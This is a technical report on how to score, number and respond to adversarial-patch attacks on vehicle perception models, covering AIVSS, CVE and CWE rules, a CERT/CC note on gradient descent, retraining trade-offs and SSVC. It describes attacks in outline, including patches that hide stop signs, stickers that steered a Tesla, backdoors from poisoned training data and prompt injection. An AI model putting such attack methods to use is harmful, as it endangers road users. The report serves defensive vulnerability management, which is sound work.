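| Opacity | Leaves no way to trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles or permissions | 0 |
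| Multi-agent | Coordinates with other agents in complex ways | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its own tools, control flow or code | 0 |

The sum is 5. If the stop-sign patch has a base score of 5.0 (an assumption for this example) and researchers have shown that it works, the uplift is 5 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 2.4. Without protection, the AIVSS score is 7.4, which is in the high band. A purely theoretical patch would score 6.3, which is medium. Publishing a working pattern therefore rightly raises the severity.

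The score also rises with the car's independence, which the CVSS base score doesn't measure directly. If the car only displays the sign and leaves the driving to a person, the factors for autonomy and tools fall to 0 and the score drops to 6.5. That is less than a point below the driverless car's score, even though the display-only car has a driver who can stop it. A careful analyst would also lower the base score for the display-only car, which would widen the gap.

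None of the ten factors in AIVSS version 0.8 measures how well the perception network resists a patch. Precize, a software vendor, lists model robustness and adversarial attack surface among the metrics in version 0.5, but neither is among the ten factors. Two cars with the same base score would get the same AIVSS score even if a patch fooled one on every pass and the other only once in a thousand passes.

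Persistence can move the score in the wrong direction. OWASP treats memory as increasing risk, so removing a car's memory of past signs would lower the illustrative score from 7.4 to 7.2. A lower score makes sense for a false sign, but not for a patch that hides a stop sign, because remembering the sign helps the car resist the patch.

None of OWASP's ten worked examples involves a vehicle. In the closest one, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a city's water treatment, and the agent shuts down the water supply. OWASP raises the base score from 6.9 to 9.2. This attack resembles one on the data passed between a car's perception and planning more than it resembles a patch on a road sign, because the attacker sends false data over a network connection.

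Across the ten examples, base scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, while AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0. Seven examples are rated critical after the uplift, compared with three before. OWASP advises users to treat scores within the same band as equivalent, so the uplift can make it harder to decide which flaw to fix first. If every perception flaw in a driverless car gets a large uplift, the car's maker would face the same difficulty.

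The large uplift is informative in some cases. For example, the score for an attack that gradually changes an assistant's goals rises from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP says that fixing the technical flaw would achieve little in this case, and that the operator should restrict what the agent can do. The equivalent for an automated vehicle might be to require a driver's confirmation before the vehicle crosses certain junctions.

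### What supports the weights

OWASP says its contributors agreed on 0.67 as a provisional value for the lowest mitigation factor, and that data from real deployments should later correct it. The ten factors count equally, so understanding written prompts adds as much to the score as acting without human approval. The value of 0.97 for a demonstrated attack rests on the argument that people can easily reuse attacks written in ordinary language. That argument is weaker for adversarial patches, which often fail on a different model.

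OWASP has used incident data in a separate project, its list of risks for applications based on language models. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the latest list gave 25% of the weight to data from 6,639 real incidents and 75% to a vote by practitioners. Misinformation rose two places, although the voters had put it near the bottom.

Incident data is also biased. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input, stayed first on OWASP's list despite few recorded incidents. OWASP says there are few because companies work hard to block it. Data on altered road signs would be even harder to interpret. A lack of recorded incidents could mean that nobody tries such attacks, that they fail, or that investigators attribute the resulting crashes to ordinary perception errors.

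The Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes another draft score, which covers ways around the safeguards of language models and doesn't apply to perception.

ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example methods for rating feasibility, and none of them is FRAME, AIVSS or Chakraborty and Chen's score. OWASP maps AIVSS to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, but that mapping doesn't give a vehicle maker a feasibility rating. A maker could still use parts of these methods as supporting evidence, such as by recording a patch's stealth next to its feasibility rating and keeping the published success rates for the same design together. Entering a whole AIVSS score into the risk matrix would be a mistake, because the base score already includes impact and the matrix would count it again.

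### Severity in proposed vulnerability records

A score is more useful if others can see which model it applies to and how the analyst reached it. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes a public database for flaws in AI systems. Each record would have 15 fields, including an identifier, the affected model and version, the root cause, the impact, the exploitability and a severity score.

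They don't give a formula for the severity score and say that a reliable one needs further research. In their view, CVSS has three main gaps when applied to AI: a fixed score can't reflect changes in a model that keeps learning, the impact metrics don't capture poorer decisions well, and attacks through data have no close equivalent in ordinary software. They suggest new metrics, such as sensitivity to adversarial inputs and susceptibility to poisoned data, but acknowledge that these would be hard to measure consistently across industries.

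In their sample record, an attacker works out whether particular data was used to train a model. They rate the severity 9.0 out of 10, citing the exposure of confidential information, medium exploitability and the wide range of affected applications. Another analyst couldn't recalculate the 9.0 from these reasons, or tell how much it would fall if the flaw affected only one application.

The stop-sign patch would probably come under "Inadequate Input Filtering", a sample weakness type from Fazelnia and colleagues that covers inputs carefully altered to mislead a model. They rate the severity of the whole type as "High to Critical". That rating is too general for a vehicle, because the same weakness could make a car miss a stop sign or a photo app mislabel a cat. Marques and colleagues had the same problem with the severity ratings in the CAPEC catalogue.

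The other fields would be more helpful for the patch. The maker could state under exploitability whether the attacker needs the model's weights or only a published pattern, and list the software versions it tested under affected products. It could also attach the success rate per pass and the test conditions as a reference, so readers could judge whether the severity score still applied to a newer version.

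Fazelnia and colleagues propose periodic reassessment, with automated tools that detect changes in a model's behaviour and update the score when the change is large enough. For a car whose perception model changes only with software updates, the obvious time to reassess is before each release. A maker could rerun the same tests on a fixed set of patched signs, but this would miss any attack design published after it chose the set.

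## Why model weaknesses rarely get vulnerability identifiers

The database record that Fazelnia and colleagues propose includes an identifier, which lets readers attach a score or a new test result to the right flaw. CVE identifiers already do this for conventional software. Weaknesses in trained models seldom get one, partly because of how the CVE rules define and count vulnerabilities, and partly because people disagree about whether an identifier would help.

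### How a flaw gets a number

The CVE Program is a voluntary international effort that authorises organisations, called numbering authorities, to assign vulnerability identifiers. Many are suppliers that number flaws in their own products. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

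Suppose researchers publish a patch that makes one car model miss stop signs, and they ask for an identifier. The process would run roughly like this:

1. The numbering authority whose scope fits best gets the first chance to assign. This would be the maker, if the maker is an authority.
2. If it declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the organisation that oversees it (its Root) decides whether a vulnerability exists. If so, the Root must direct another authority to assign an identifier.
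3. The assigning authority works out how many vulnerabilities there are, mainly by asking whether each could be fixed without fixing the others.
4. It publishes a record that names at least one affected product, gives the type or cause of the flaw if known, and cites a public reference.

If a supplier says its own product has a vulnerability, other authorities should agree, but the Root can disagree with a supplier's denial if the flaw is already public.

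Several provisions favour assigning an identifier for the adversarial patch. An authority must not base its decision solely on whether a product uses machine learning, and it should assign an identifier whether or not a fix is available. If it can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should assign one anyway, so that people can at least discuss the issue under a common name.

### Which policy the patch violates

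A carmaker may have no written policy that altered signs must not change what the car does. Most people would probably consider such a policy implicit in a car that drives itself. This is harder to argue for a car that only displays the sign and leaves stopping to the driver.

The rules on physical attacks are a bigger obstacle. Authorities should not treat a physical attack as a vulnerability unless the product has a specific security feature, supported claim or policy that defends against it. The CVE Program lists theft, damage and physical access to a processor as examples of what doesn't count. An attacker can put an adversarial patch on a sign without touching the car, so it is unclear whether this rule applies, just as it was unclear whether CVSS should class the attack vector as physical. If it does apply, advertising resistance to altered signs could expose a maker to a CVE record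 that it would have avoided by making no such claim.

Another provision excludes the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective. This provision probably doesn't apply to a stop sign detector, even though such a detector is imperfect. It mentions detection together with techniques that block exploits, which suggests that it refers to security tools such as malware scanners.

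The exclusion closest to laser spoofing covers brute-force attacks such as radio jamming. A laser that blinds a lidar resembles jamming, but one that makes the lidar record a nonexistent car needs precise timing and is much more like a forged message, so the exclusion probably wouldn't cover the second attack.

### One flaw or thousands

Even if the patch qualifies, the authority has to decide whether the flaw belongs to one set of trained weights, to a network architecture, or to gradient descent itself. That choice determines how many identifiers it assigns.

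| Location of the flaw | Number of identifiers | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | One, shared by every product with those weights | A retrained version may or may not have the same flaw |
| An architecture | One if there is no secure way to use it, otherwise one per vulnerable implementation | Two networks with the same architecture can respond differently to the same patch |
| Gradient descent | One for everything, if there is no secure way to use it | The identifier doesn't distinguish one car from another |

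The first row assumes that weights count as shared code, which the rules don't specify. It would fit the case of a supplier that sells the same sign classifier to three carmakers. If each carmaker fine-tunes the classifier, nobody may know whether the three versions still share the flaw. In that case the authority should assign separate identifiers.

In the tests on commercial cars, patches fooled only one car, which is some evidence for assigning identifiers to products. A flaw in gradient descent can't explain that difference, since all the cars' networks were presumably trained that way. The results also don't show that the weights were responsible, because a car's memory of past signs can also affect the outcome. A record for the vulnerable car could reasonably name its sign recognition function and software version, and leave open which part was at fault.

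Patch designs raise the same counting problem. If retraining stops one design but not another, the two look independently fixable, so one model would get two identifiers, and a third when someone publishes the next design. If the authority is unsure whether the fixes are independent, it should assign a single identifier. That seems more practical for patches, although the maker could never mark the record as completely fixed.

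### CERT/CC's note on gradient descent

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, placed the weakness in the training algorithm. It published Vulnerability Note VU#425163 in March 2020. Training, as the note describes it, looks for the weights θ that minimise the expected loss L, which measures how far the network's output f(θ, x) for an input x is from the correct label y:

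θ* = the θ that minimises E[L(f(θ, x), y)]

Finding the exact minimum is often too hard to compute, so gradient descent settles for weights θ̂ that are good enough. An attacker can then look for a second input x′ that differs from x by less than some small amount ε but gets a different label:

f(θ̂, x) = y, but f(θ̂, x′) = y′

This description fits faint noise over a whole image better than a patch, which changes a small area a lot. CERT/CC nevertheless counts attacks with physical objects as the same vulnerability. Its examples include eyeglass frames that fool face recognition and stickers on a closed road that made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes in a 2019 demonstration. Known attacks took from seconds to weeks to compute on ordinary hardware.

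CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended training and testing models on adversarial inputs and using the layered defences that any software should have. It warned that adversarial training makes attacks harder but not impossible.

Because the note describes a general problem, it lists no affected vendors, and CERT/CC notified none. It mentions Tesla only in an example. A carmaker can learn from it that an attacker may be able to fool its network, but not whether a particular adversarial patch works on a particular car.

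### What would happen if the algorithm had an identifier

VU#425163 is CERT/CC's own number, and the note has no CVE identifier. Spring and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the note, examined what would happen if it got one. They compared the flaw with the rules in force in 2020:

- **Acknowledgement by the vendor.** Gradient descent has no vendor. MD5, a cryptographic algorithm with known weaknesses, at least has a standards body that maintains its specification, and it has an identifier, CVE-2004-2761.
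- **Violation of a policy.** An acceptable error rate could serve as the policy. An attacker who makes a rare misclassification common would then violate it, although security analysts find such statistical policies hard to reason about.
- **Negative impact.** Some systems trained by gradient descent would suffer no security harm, but others surely would.
- **Number of vulnerabilities.** Programmers can avoid the known errors of floating-point arithmetic, so each program that fails to do so gets its own identifier. Nobody knows a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so a single identifier would cover all of them.

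One analysis concluded that an earlier version of the CVE rules supported assigning an identifier to gradient descent. The present rules contain much the same provision on counting vulnerabilities, and the CVE Program now cites its record for the MD5 hash function as an example of how a technology can become insecure over time. But a record must also identify an affected product by details such as its supplier, name and version, and it is hard to see what those would be for gradient descent.

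Several of the paper's authors and CERT/CC's analysts still thought the flaw belonged in a catalogue of weakness types, because nobody owns the gradient descent algorithm and attackers can't reach the inputs of every model trained with it. They also worried about organisations that give staff a deadline to fix every flaw that has a CVE identifier. When US government rules require agencies to patch "known" vulnerabilities, this usually means those in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with CVE identifiers. If gradient descent had an identifier, staff under such rules would be required to fix a flaw that nobody could fix.

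The second reason is weak for a car because its cameras face a public road. The third is more serious. A carmaker could meet a deadline for fixing a flaw in its Bluetooth software by issuing an update, but only partial fixes are available for a patch attack. Spring and colleagues said it was unclear whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

### An identifier for one trained model

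Spring and colleagues then tried the same exercise with trained models. They used a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO v2, both trained on COCO, a public image collection. Versions of these models had been downloadable for years, so a record could name a file and version. They called the imaginary identifier "CVE-tee".

A record that lists a particular model could give much more specific advice than a record for gradient descent, such as using an infrared camera because a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed one. An engineer could also check whether a product contains the listed model. Checking for a training method would be almost impossible because vendors rarely disclose it.

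Assigning identifiers to trained models would be hard to scale. As of 2020, an attacker who knew a model's defences could defeat any trained model, so every released model would have open identifiers. Other developers had reimplemented and retrained both detectors many times, and someone would have to work out which versions were affected. Most records would probably get critical CVSS scores, for the same reason that gradient descent scored 10.0. Researchers might also stop sharing models if they thought an identifier would hurt their reputation.

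The number of new identifiers may be less of a problem than it sounds. Spring and colleagues estimated that models would add no more than several hundred a year, compared with about 20,000 assigned for all products in 2019. That estimate is six years old, and it must depend heavily on whether a new adversarial patch against an old model gets its own identifier.

CVE-2019-8760, which concerns Apple's Face ID, may be a precedent for giving a model weakness an identifier, since Apple's stated fix was to improve the machine learning models. The case avoids most of the difficulties with the sign patch because Face ID has a single supplier that could issue an update, and its purpose is to keep the wrong person out. A car's sign recognition also has a supplier, but its purpose is to read signs, and a maker could argue that it never promised the system would resist tampering.

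### CWE-1039 and the records that cite it

The weakness catalogue already has an entry for adversarial inputs, CWE-1039. It covers products that use machine learning or another automated method to recognise images, sounds or similar data, but don't properly handle inputs altered or constructed to cause a wrong result. The patched stop sign fits this description well. An entry describes a type of weakness rather than a flaw in a particular car, so nobody has to notify a vendor or settle who owns the problem.

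In 2020, the catalogue covered few attacks on machine learning. Spring and colleagues compared it with a list by Kumar and colleagues of 11 ways in which attackers can make machine learning fail. CWE-1039 matched only the perturbation attack, which suggested that the catalogue needed at least ten more entries. The unmatched attacks included data poisoning and backdoors. They also included adversarial objects in the physical world, which Kumar and colleagues list separately, although the wording of CWE-1039 seems broad enough to cover them.

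CVE records can cite a CWE entry as the type of flaw, and GCVE's *CWE-1039*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists records that cite this one. They include two rather different products:

| Record | Product | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-20071 | Cisco firewalls and other products with the Snort detection engine | Crafted file-transfer traffic gets past inspection |
| CVE-2025-26644 | Microsoft's Windows Hello, which can log users in by face | An unauthorised person can pass as someone else |

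The Windows Hello record is close to the purpose of CWE-1039. Like the sign patch, it involves a system that has to recognise something an attacker can present to a sensor. The Cisco record describes a flaw in Snort's handling of FTP, a file-transfer protocol, and doesn't mention a trained model. Counting the records that cite CWE-1039 would therefore overstate the number of attacks on learned recognition.

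Neither record concerns a vehicle's perception model, but a search by weakness type could miss one that does. An authority may choose a different type for the same flaw, or leave the type out at first if it can't determine one. A maker checking for earlier cases would also have to search by product and supplier.

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) took a broader approach to records published from 2021 to 2025. It used several software agents in an actor-critic design, in which one part proposes an answer and another criticises it, to sort the records into three categories: not related to AI, AI supply chain, and adversarial AI. These categories matter because a record about an AI product often concerns ordinary code, such as the part that loads a model file. Only the adversarial category would include something like the sign patch.

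Because the method relies on published records, a short or misleading description could put a flaw in the wrong category, and the Cisco record shows how easily this could happen. The method also can't measure how many model weaknesses never got a record. A small adversarial category could mean that such flaws are rare in products, that nobody reports them, or that numbering authorities reject them.

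### The argument over numbering models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE identifiers to AI models. NVIDIA supplies AI models and the hardware and software that run them, so it has an interest in how many flaws count against a model, but its argument still deserves an answer. It proposes two tests for a CVE identifier: whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to the model for an identifier to help users find and fix it. In NVIDIA's view, the answer to both is nearly always no.

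NVIDIA compares the model to a database behind a badly written website. If the website passes a visitor's text straight to the database, the visitor can extract data with a crafted query, but the database works as designed and the flaw is in the website. Likewise, a model that reads an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign is applying its trained parameters. NVIDIA argues that the failure is in the surrounding application, which doesn't detect or limit adversarial inputs.

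The comparison works less well on a road. A web developer can reliably separate a visitor's text from a database command, but a carmaker has no equivalent method for a street scene and can't restrict who puts objects in front of the camera. It can check a sign against a map or a second sensor, but that catches only some errors.

NVIDIA's reasoning also doesn't rule out a vulnerability record for the car. If the application is at fault, that means the driving software, which has a supplier and a version, and a flaw in it has a security consequence. It might even be better to assign the identifier to the vehicle than to the weights, because the maker can address the flaw outside the neural network. This would also avoid the question of which weights count as the same.

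The second test is the stronger part of the argument, because a maker would learn nothing new from a record stating only that neural networks are susceptible to adversarial inputs. But a finding that a published adversarial patch works on one car and fails on three others is more specific, and owners of the vulnerable car might want to know about it. NVIDIA describes CVE identifiers as a way to track fixable weaknesses, which is narrower than the CVE Program's rules. Under those rules, authorities should assign an identifier to a vulnerability even when no fix exists.

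Kumar and colleagues, however, argued in 2020 that the industry lacked a way to track, score and respond to vulnerabilities in machine-learning systems under attack. According to Spring and colleagues, their wider project, led by Microsoft and Harvard, tried to give software developers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* also supports building new AI vulnerability standards into frameworks such as the CVE Program. The company sells security products and would presumably benefit from a longer list of recognised threats.

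Spring and colleagues think an identifier would help even if it led to no immediate fix, because it would give researchers who attack models and engineers who run products something shared to discuss. The two groups have few regular channels between them. This seems a fair argument for numbering a few well-tested cases, but it is a weak argument for numbering every model, since engineers would soon learn to ignore records they can't act on.

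### Where both sides accept an identifier

NVIDIA makes one exception, for poisoned training data that plants a reproducible backdoor in a specific weight file. People can track such a file as a discrete object, although NVIDIA thinks supply-chain controls are often the better remedy. The CVE Program's rules also allow authorities to treat a product that someone has modified to be malicious as a vulnerability, and they list backdoors as an example.

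The poisoned sign classifier is therefore a better candidate for an identifier than the patched sign. If the supplier sold the same classifier to several makers, one identifier could cover all their cars, and each maker could look up its own software versions in the record. The record could also list a version trained on clean data as the fix.

Some cases would remain difficult. If the poison is in a public dataset, the authority has to decide whether the vulnerable product is the dataset or each model trained on it. Spring and colleagues left that question for future work. Authorities shouldn't assign identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, so if the supplier's classifier was never on public sale, the record might have to name the cars instead. The backdoored models that researchers build for experiments get no identifiers, because the rules exclude flaws deliberately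 created for research.

### The CVE Program's own position

The CVE Program formed an AI working group in August 2024, according to *No CVE No Problem The Dangerous Blind Spot in AI Security*, an article from the security company Zafran. Minutes from January 2025 show that the group was drafting a document to clarify when AI-related vulnerabilities should get identifiers (CVE Board, 2025).

By October the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products with AI in them, focusing on prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. According to the minutes (CVE Board, 2025), the group thought most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's position but allows for exceptions. The Board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and it wanted clearer guidance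 on how to tell a vulnerability from a weakness or an exploit.

Zafran also reports the group's early conclusion that prompt injections generally wouldn't qualify for an identifier if they merely get past a detector, but could if they expose personal data or hidden functions. Applied to cars by analogy, this would favour judging an attack by its result. A patch that only lowers a detector's confidence would probably not qualify, while one that sends a car through a junction might. However, the working group's draft was about software products, and the minutes contain nothing about road signs or sensors.

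In July 2026 the CVE Program held an online forum on using AI to find flaws in software. The notes published afterwards (CVE Program, 2026) contain no position on identifiers for weaknesses in models. The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* has a similar focus and would let leading AI companies assign identifiers to flaws that their systems find in other people's products.

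The problems described at the forum may still indirectly affect whether model weaknesses get identifiers. Participants reported sharp increases in reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms, and backlogs in publishing records. Numbering authorities under that pressure will probably be reluctant to take on flaws that are hard to verify and have no complete fix. Verifying an adversarial patch on a road sign takes a car, a road and many passes, whereas a person can often reproduce a software flaw at a desk.

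The rules that took effect the following month contain no separate guidance on adversarial inputs, but they require the program to consider updating its guidance if a consensus develops around a new kind of vulnerability-like issue. A few well-documented vehicle cases could therefore have more influence than another general debate.

### Other places to record a weakness

CERT/CC's notes can describe problems that fall outside the CVE Program, as VU#425163 did, and a note could in principle cover one adversarial patch and one car. MITRE ATLAS instead catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies, and the AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near misses involving AI in use.

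| Registry | What an entry describes | Use for the sign patch |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | One vulnerability in named products | Could link a patch to affected software versions |
| CWE | A type of weakness | Gives different makers' test results a common category |
| CERT/CC notes | A problem, with or without a CVE identifier | Could warn several makers about one pattern |
| MITRE ATLAS | An attack technique | Helps an analyst list attack paths in a TARA |
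| AI Incident Database | An event that caused or nearly caused harm | Shows whether anyone has used such an attack on the road |

Only the first and third could show a maker that a particular pattern works on its car. An incident database would show this only after a near miss or a crash, and only if somebody recognised the pattern as the cause.

How a sign patch is disclosed matters more than which registry lists it. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor and gives it time to respond before informing the public. Spring and colleagues found that researchers who attack machine-learning models usually publish without warning. Publishing a sign patch can itself raise the attack's feasibility rating. A few months' notice would let the vehicle maker test the patch and at least add a check against the map.

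Proposals for coordinated flaw disclosure extend this practice to AI failures that may not count as security vulnerabilities, such as biased or unreliable outputs. That would suit perception errors whose cause is unclear. A researcher could report that a car misses partly covered stop signs without first proving that the failure violates a security policy. The carmaker would still need someone to receive the report and a way to pass it on to the model's supplier.

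Until a public identifier is available, a maker can give each tested attack an internal number and file the test records under that number. Citing CWE-1039 as the weakness type would make the records easier to match with those of a supplier or another maker. The maker would also have to monitor research papers, because a scanning tool that looks only for CVE identifiers won't report a new adversarial patch.

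## What follows a rating: retraining, monitoring and vehicle approval

Suppose a vehicle maker reads about a printed pattern that hides stop signs from a camera. Its engineers print the pattern, drive past it and find that it works on one of their cars. Anyone can now copy the pattern, so the attack's feasibility is high under the attack-potential method. Combined with severe impact, this gives a risk value of 5. A software update can't remove the weakness completely, so the maker has to choose among partial measures.

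### Treating the risk of a patched stop sign

ISO/SAE 21434 lists four treatments: avoiding a risk, reducing it, sharing it and retaining it.

To avoid the risk, a robotaxi operator could keep its cars away from junctions where the camera is their only source of information about the stop sign. A maker whose car only displays signs could switch the display off. Avoidance is the most reliable treatment, but it reduces what the product can do.

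A check against a stored map reduces the risk, because the car stops for any stop sign on the map even when the camera misses it. Suppose the pattern works on 5% of passes and the map lacks 2% of stop signs. For signs chosen at random, the car would miss the stop on 0.1% of passes. An attacker who knows that a junction is too new to be on the map would succeed on 5% of passes there. A second camera is less useful if it runs the same network, because the pattern would probably work on both.

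Sharing the risk through insurance or a supplier contract changes who pays after a crash, but it doesn't prevent the attack from making the car run a stop sign. A contract can help indirectly if it requires the supplier to deliver a retrained model within a few weeks.

A maker that retains the risk has to record why it is acceptable. A good reason would be that the current software version stopped for every published pattern on 299 passes, in several kinds of light and at speeds up to 35 mph. Someone can check that reason later, and it clearly lapses when the software changes. "No known attacks on the road" is a much weaker reason, because such attacks are hard to recognise.

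### What retraining changes

A programmer can usually fix a Bluetooth flaw by changing a few lines of code, and a test can show that the car now rejects the malicious message. Adversarial retraining can change every weight in the network. It may make the adversarial pattern work less often, but it may also make the network misread signs it used to read correctly.

*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a competition to make an image classifier resist subtle noise. The winning entry needed additional training on over a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. Altered images still fooled it more than half the time. These figures come from general image classification, so a sign classifier, which has a narrower task, might lose much less accuracy.

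Even a small loss of accuracy on ordinary signs matters, because they vastly outnumber patched ones. Suppose one pass in a million involves a patched sign, and retraining lowers the attack's success rate from 50% to 10% of those passes. That prevents 0.4 missed stops per million passes. If retraining also makes the car miss an extra 0.01% of ordinary stop signs, it adds about 100 missed stops per million passes. An attacker can choose a dangerous junction, but a missed stop there would have to do 250 times as much harm as one at an ordinary sign to make the retraining worthwhile. A TARA on its own would show this retraining as an improvement, so the safety team has to see the same test results.

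Retraining can also work well against one attack and hardly at all against another. Take a car that remembers signs and has five separate chances to recognise each one. Suppose retraining lowers an attack's success rate from 90% to 60% per chance, and the chances are independent:

| Attack | Success per pass before | Success per pass after |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a real sign | 59% | 8% |
| Showing a false sign | Over 99.9% | 99% |

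Some defences against one kind of attack may make the opposite kind easier. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image but helps them make tanks appear where there are none. They describe the evidence for this effect as early.

Cost can rule out retraining. According to Lohn and Hoffman, OpenAI left a bug in its language model GPT-3 because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. A carmaker may have a smaller model to train, but it also has to repeat its road and simulation tests.

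Tests of a retrained model need to include attackers who adapt to it. Redesigning the pattern made a large difference in the simulated drives, so testing only with the old pattern isn't enough. The maker should give its testers the new weights and enough time to design new patterns. If they haven't found a working pattern after three months, that is decent evidence that an attacker with similar skill and time would also fail, but weaker evidence that one with a year would.

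Retraining can make an attack succeed far less often without lowering its rating. In the earlier illustration, if retraining only cuts the success rate from 50% to 10%, the risk value stays at 5 because copying a published pattern takes no more effort than before. The maker would have to report the success rate separately to show the improvement. If retraining defeats every published pattern, an attacker has to design a new one, and the risk value falls from 5 to 3.

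### Disclosing a flaw with no complete fix

Lohn and Hoffman argue that disclosure practices depend too much on the expectation that a vendor will issue a fix. Some organisations keep a flaw secret if no fix is possible or if the product already has other known flaws. The British government's policy, for example, is not to disclose vulnerabilities in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", since fixing just one would bring no security benefit. Applying that reasoning to neural networks could leave many users unaware of the risk.

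Their alternative is to disclose flaws to users as well as vendors, along with measures that limit the harm. This suits a robotaxi operator, which can change its routes the same day. A private owner can do little except watch junctions more carefully or switch off automated driving. Road authorities should probably also be told about attacks that alter signs, since their crews can inspect and clean the signs.

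Lohn and Hoffman also want disclosures to include working attacks more often, because security teams may have no other way to tell whether their own system is affected. They consider this less risky than publishing attacks on ordinary software, since attacks on learned models often fail outside the laboratory. The tests on commercial cars partly support this view, as most of the patches failed. But a pattern that does work is easy to copy, so vehicle makers should still get advance notice.

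They also expect many flaws to be specific to one user, because systems such as speech recognition adapt to individuals. This applies less to cars, since cars of the same type often share one model, and a successful test on one is therefore useful evidence about the rest.

### A decision instead of a score

Stakeholder-specific vulnerability categorisation (SSVC) is a method for deciding how soon to act on a flaw. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* explains that suppliers and deployers (the organisations that use a product) make different decisions about the same flaw. Both choose from four outcomes: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle and immediate.

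For a supplier, CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation* has four inputs. The vehicle maker is the supplier here, and its answers for the published stop-sign pattern might be:

1. **Exploitation: public proof of concept.** The pattern is public, but there is no reliable evidence that anyone has used it on the road.
2. **Utility: laborious.** Somebody has to put up each copy by hand, and each success gives the attacker control over very little.
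3. **Technical impact: partial.** The attacker influences one function, and only some of the time.
4. **Public safety impact: significant.** A missed stop can injure people.

The outcome is out-of-cycle, which means the maker should take people off other projects to develop a fix or a mitigation and release it when it is ready. By contrast, the TARA method based on the attack vector alone can give the same pattern a risk value too low for many makers to act on.

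The second and third answers are open to dispute. An analyst might call the pattern "efficient" because one copy can affect every passing car. Another might treat the sign classifier alone as the vulnerable software. A pattern that lets the attacker choose the classifier's output would then give total control. With significant public safety impact, the outcomes are:

| Evidence of exploitation | Laborious and partial | Efficient, total or both |
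|---|---|---|
| No public pattern | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Public pattern | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Attacks on the road | Immediate | Immediate |

The disagreement moves the outcome by at most one step, fewer than the three steps in risk value that separated the TARA methods. The success rate has little effect on the outcome. CERT/CC's definition of partial impact includes "an importantly low stochastic opportunity for total control", but no input distinguishes a pattern that works on 5% of passes from one that works on 50%.

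A robotaxi operator would use the deployer's version, CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*. The pattern is public, and the attacker can't automate the attack. CERT/CC defines exposure in terms of networks, but "open" is the closest level for a camera that faces a public road. The outcome then depends on human impact, which combines harm to people with harm to the organisation's work. If human impact is high, the outcome is "scheduled"; if it is very high, the outcome is "out-of-cycle".

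The boundary between those levels is odd for cars. A catastrophic safety impact makes human impact very high, and CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* lists both multiple deaths and the loss of the whole physical system containing the software as conditions for catastrophic. If one condition is enough, a crash that writes off the car could rank above one that kills a single pedestrian and leaves the car repairable. An operator should settle this before it has a case to rate.

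SSVC handles partial measures fairly well. A map check that reliably interrupts the attack could change the exposure from open to controlled, which would lower the outcome from out-of-cycle to scheduled when human impact is very high. CERT/CC considers the analysis complete after a remediation, but not after a mitigation, because a mitigation may stop working. Retraining that only lowers the attack's success rate is a mitigation, so the operator has to keep the case open.

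The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has its own version of *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. The outcomes run from Track to Act, and public well-being is one of the five inputs.

### When to rate again

The ratings for a learned system can go out of date without anyone touching the car. The maker should at least repeat the relevant part of the analysis after these changes:

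| Change | What to check again | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New model weights | Success rate and feasibility | An old pattern may fail, and one that used to fail may work |
| A newly published attack | Feasibility | Copying may replace months of design work |
| A wider operating area | Impact and existing treatments | Roads may be faster, or the map less complete |
| New tracking or braking settings | Success rate per pass | Gentle braking left simulated cars too little room to stop |

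Checking every published pattern on the road before each release may be impractical. A maker could run them all in simulation and test the most successful ones on a track. It should also keep the previous model available so that it can revert if the new one proves more vulnerable. Reverting would bring back the old model's weaknesses, so its ratings need to remain on file.

### Monitoring without vulnerability identifiers

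Under ISO/SAE 21434, companies collect security information throughout a product's life and use triggers, such as the name of a component or supplier, to pick out what might affect them. This works well for a software library. When a flaw is published with a CVE identifier, a tool finds the library in the car's parts list and an engineer investigates. Weaknesses in trained models seldom get identifiers, so the same tool would miss the stop-sign pattern.

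The maker can instead monitor research papers and published attack code for attacks on the tasks and model designs used in its cars. If a paper describes how to hide signs from YOLO detectors, the maker should run a test if the car uses a related detector. A narrow search is risky, however, because an attack developed against one model can also work on others. If the maker doesn't know which design its sign classifier uses, the supplier may have to disclose it.

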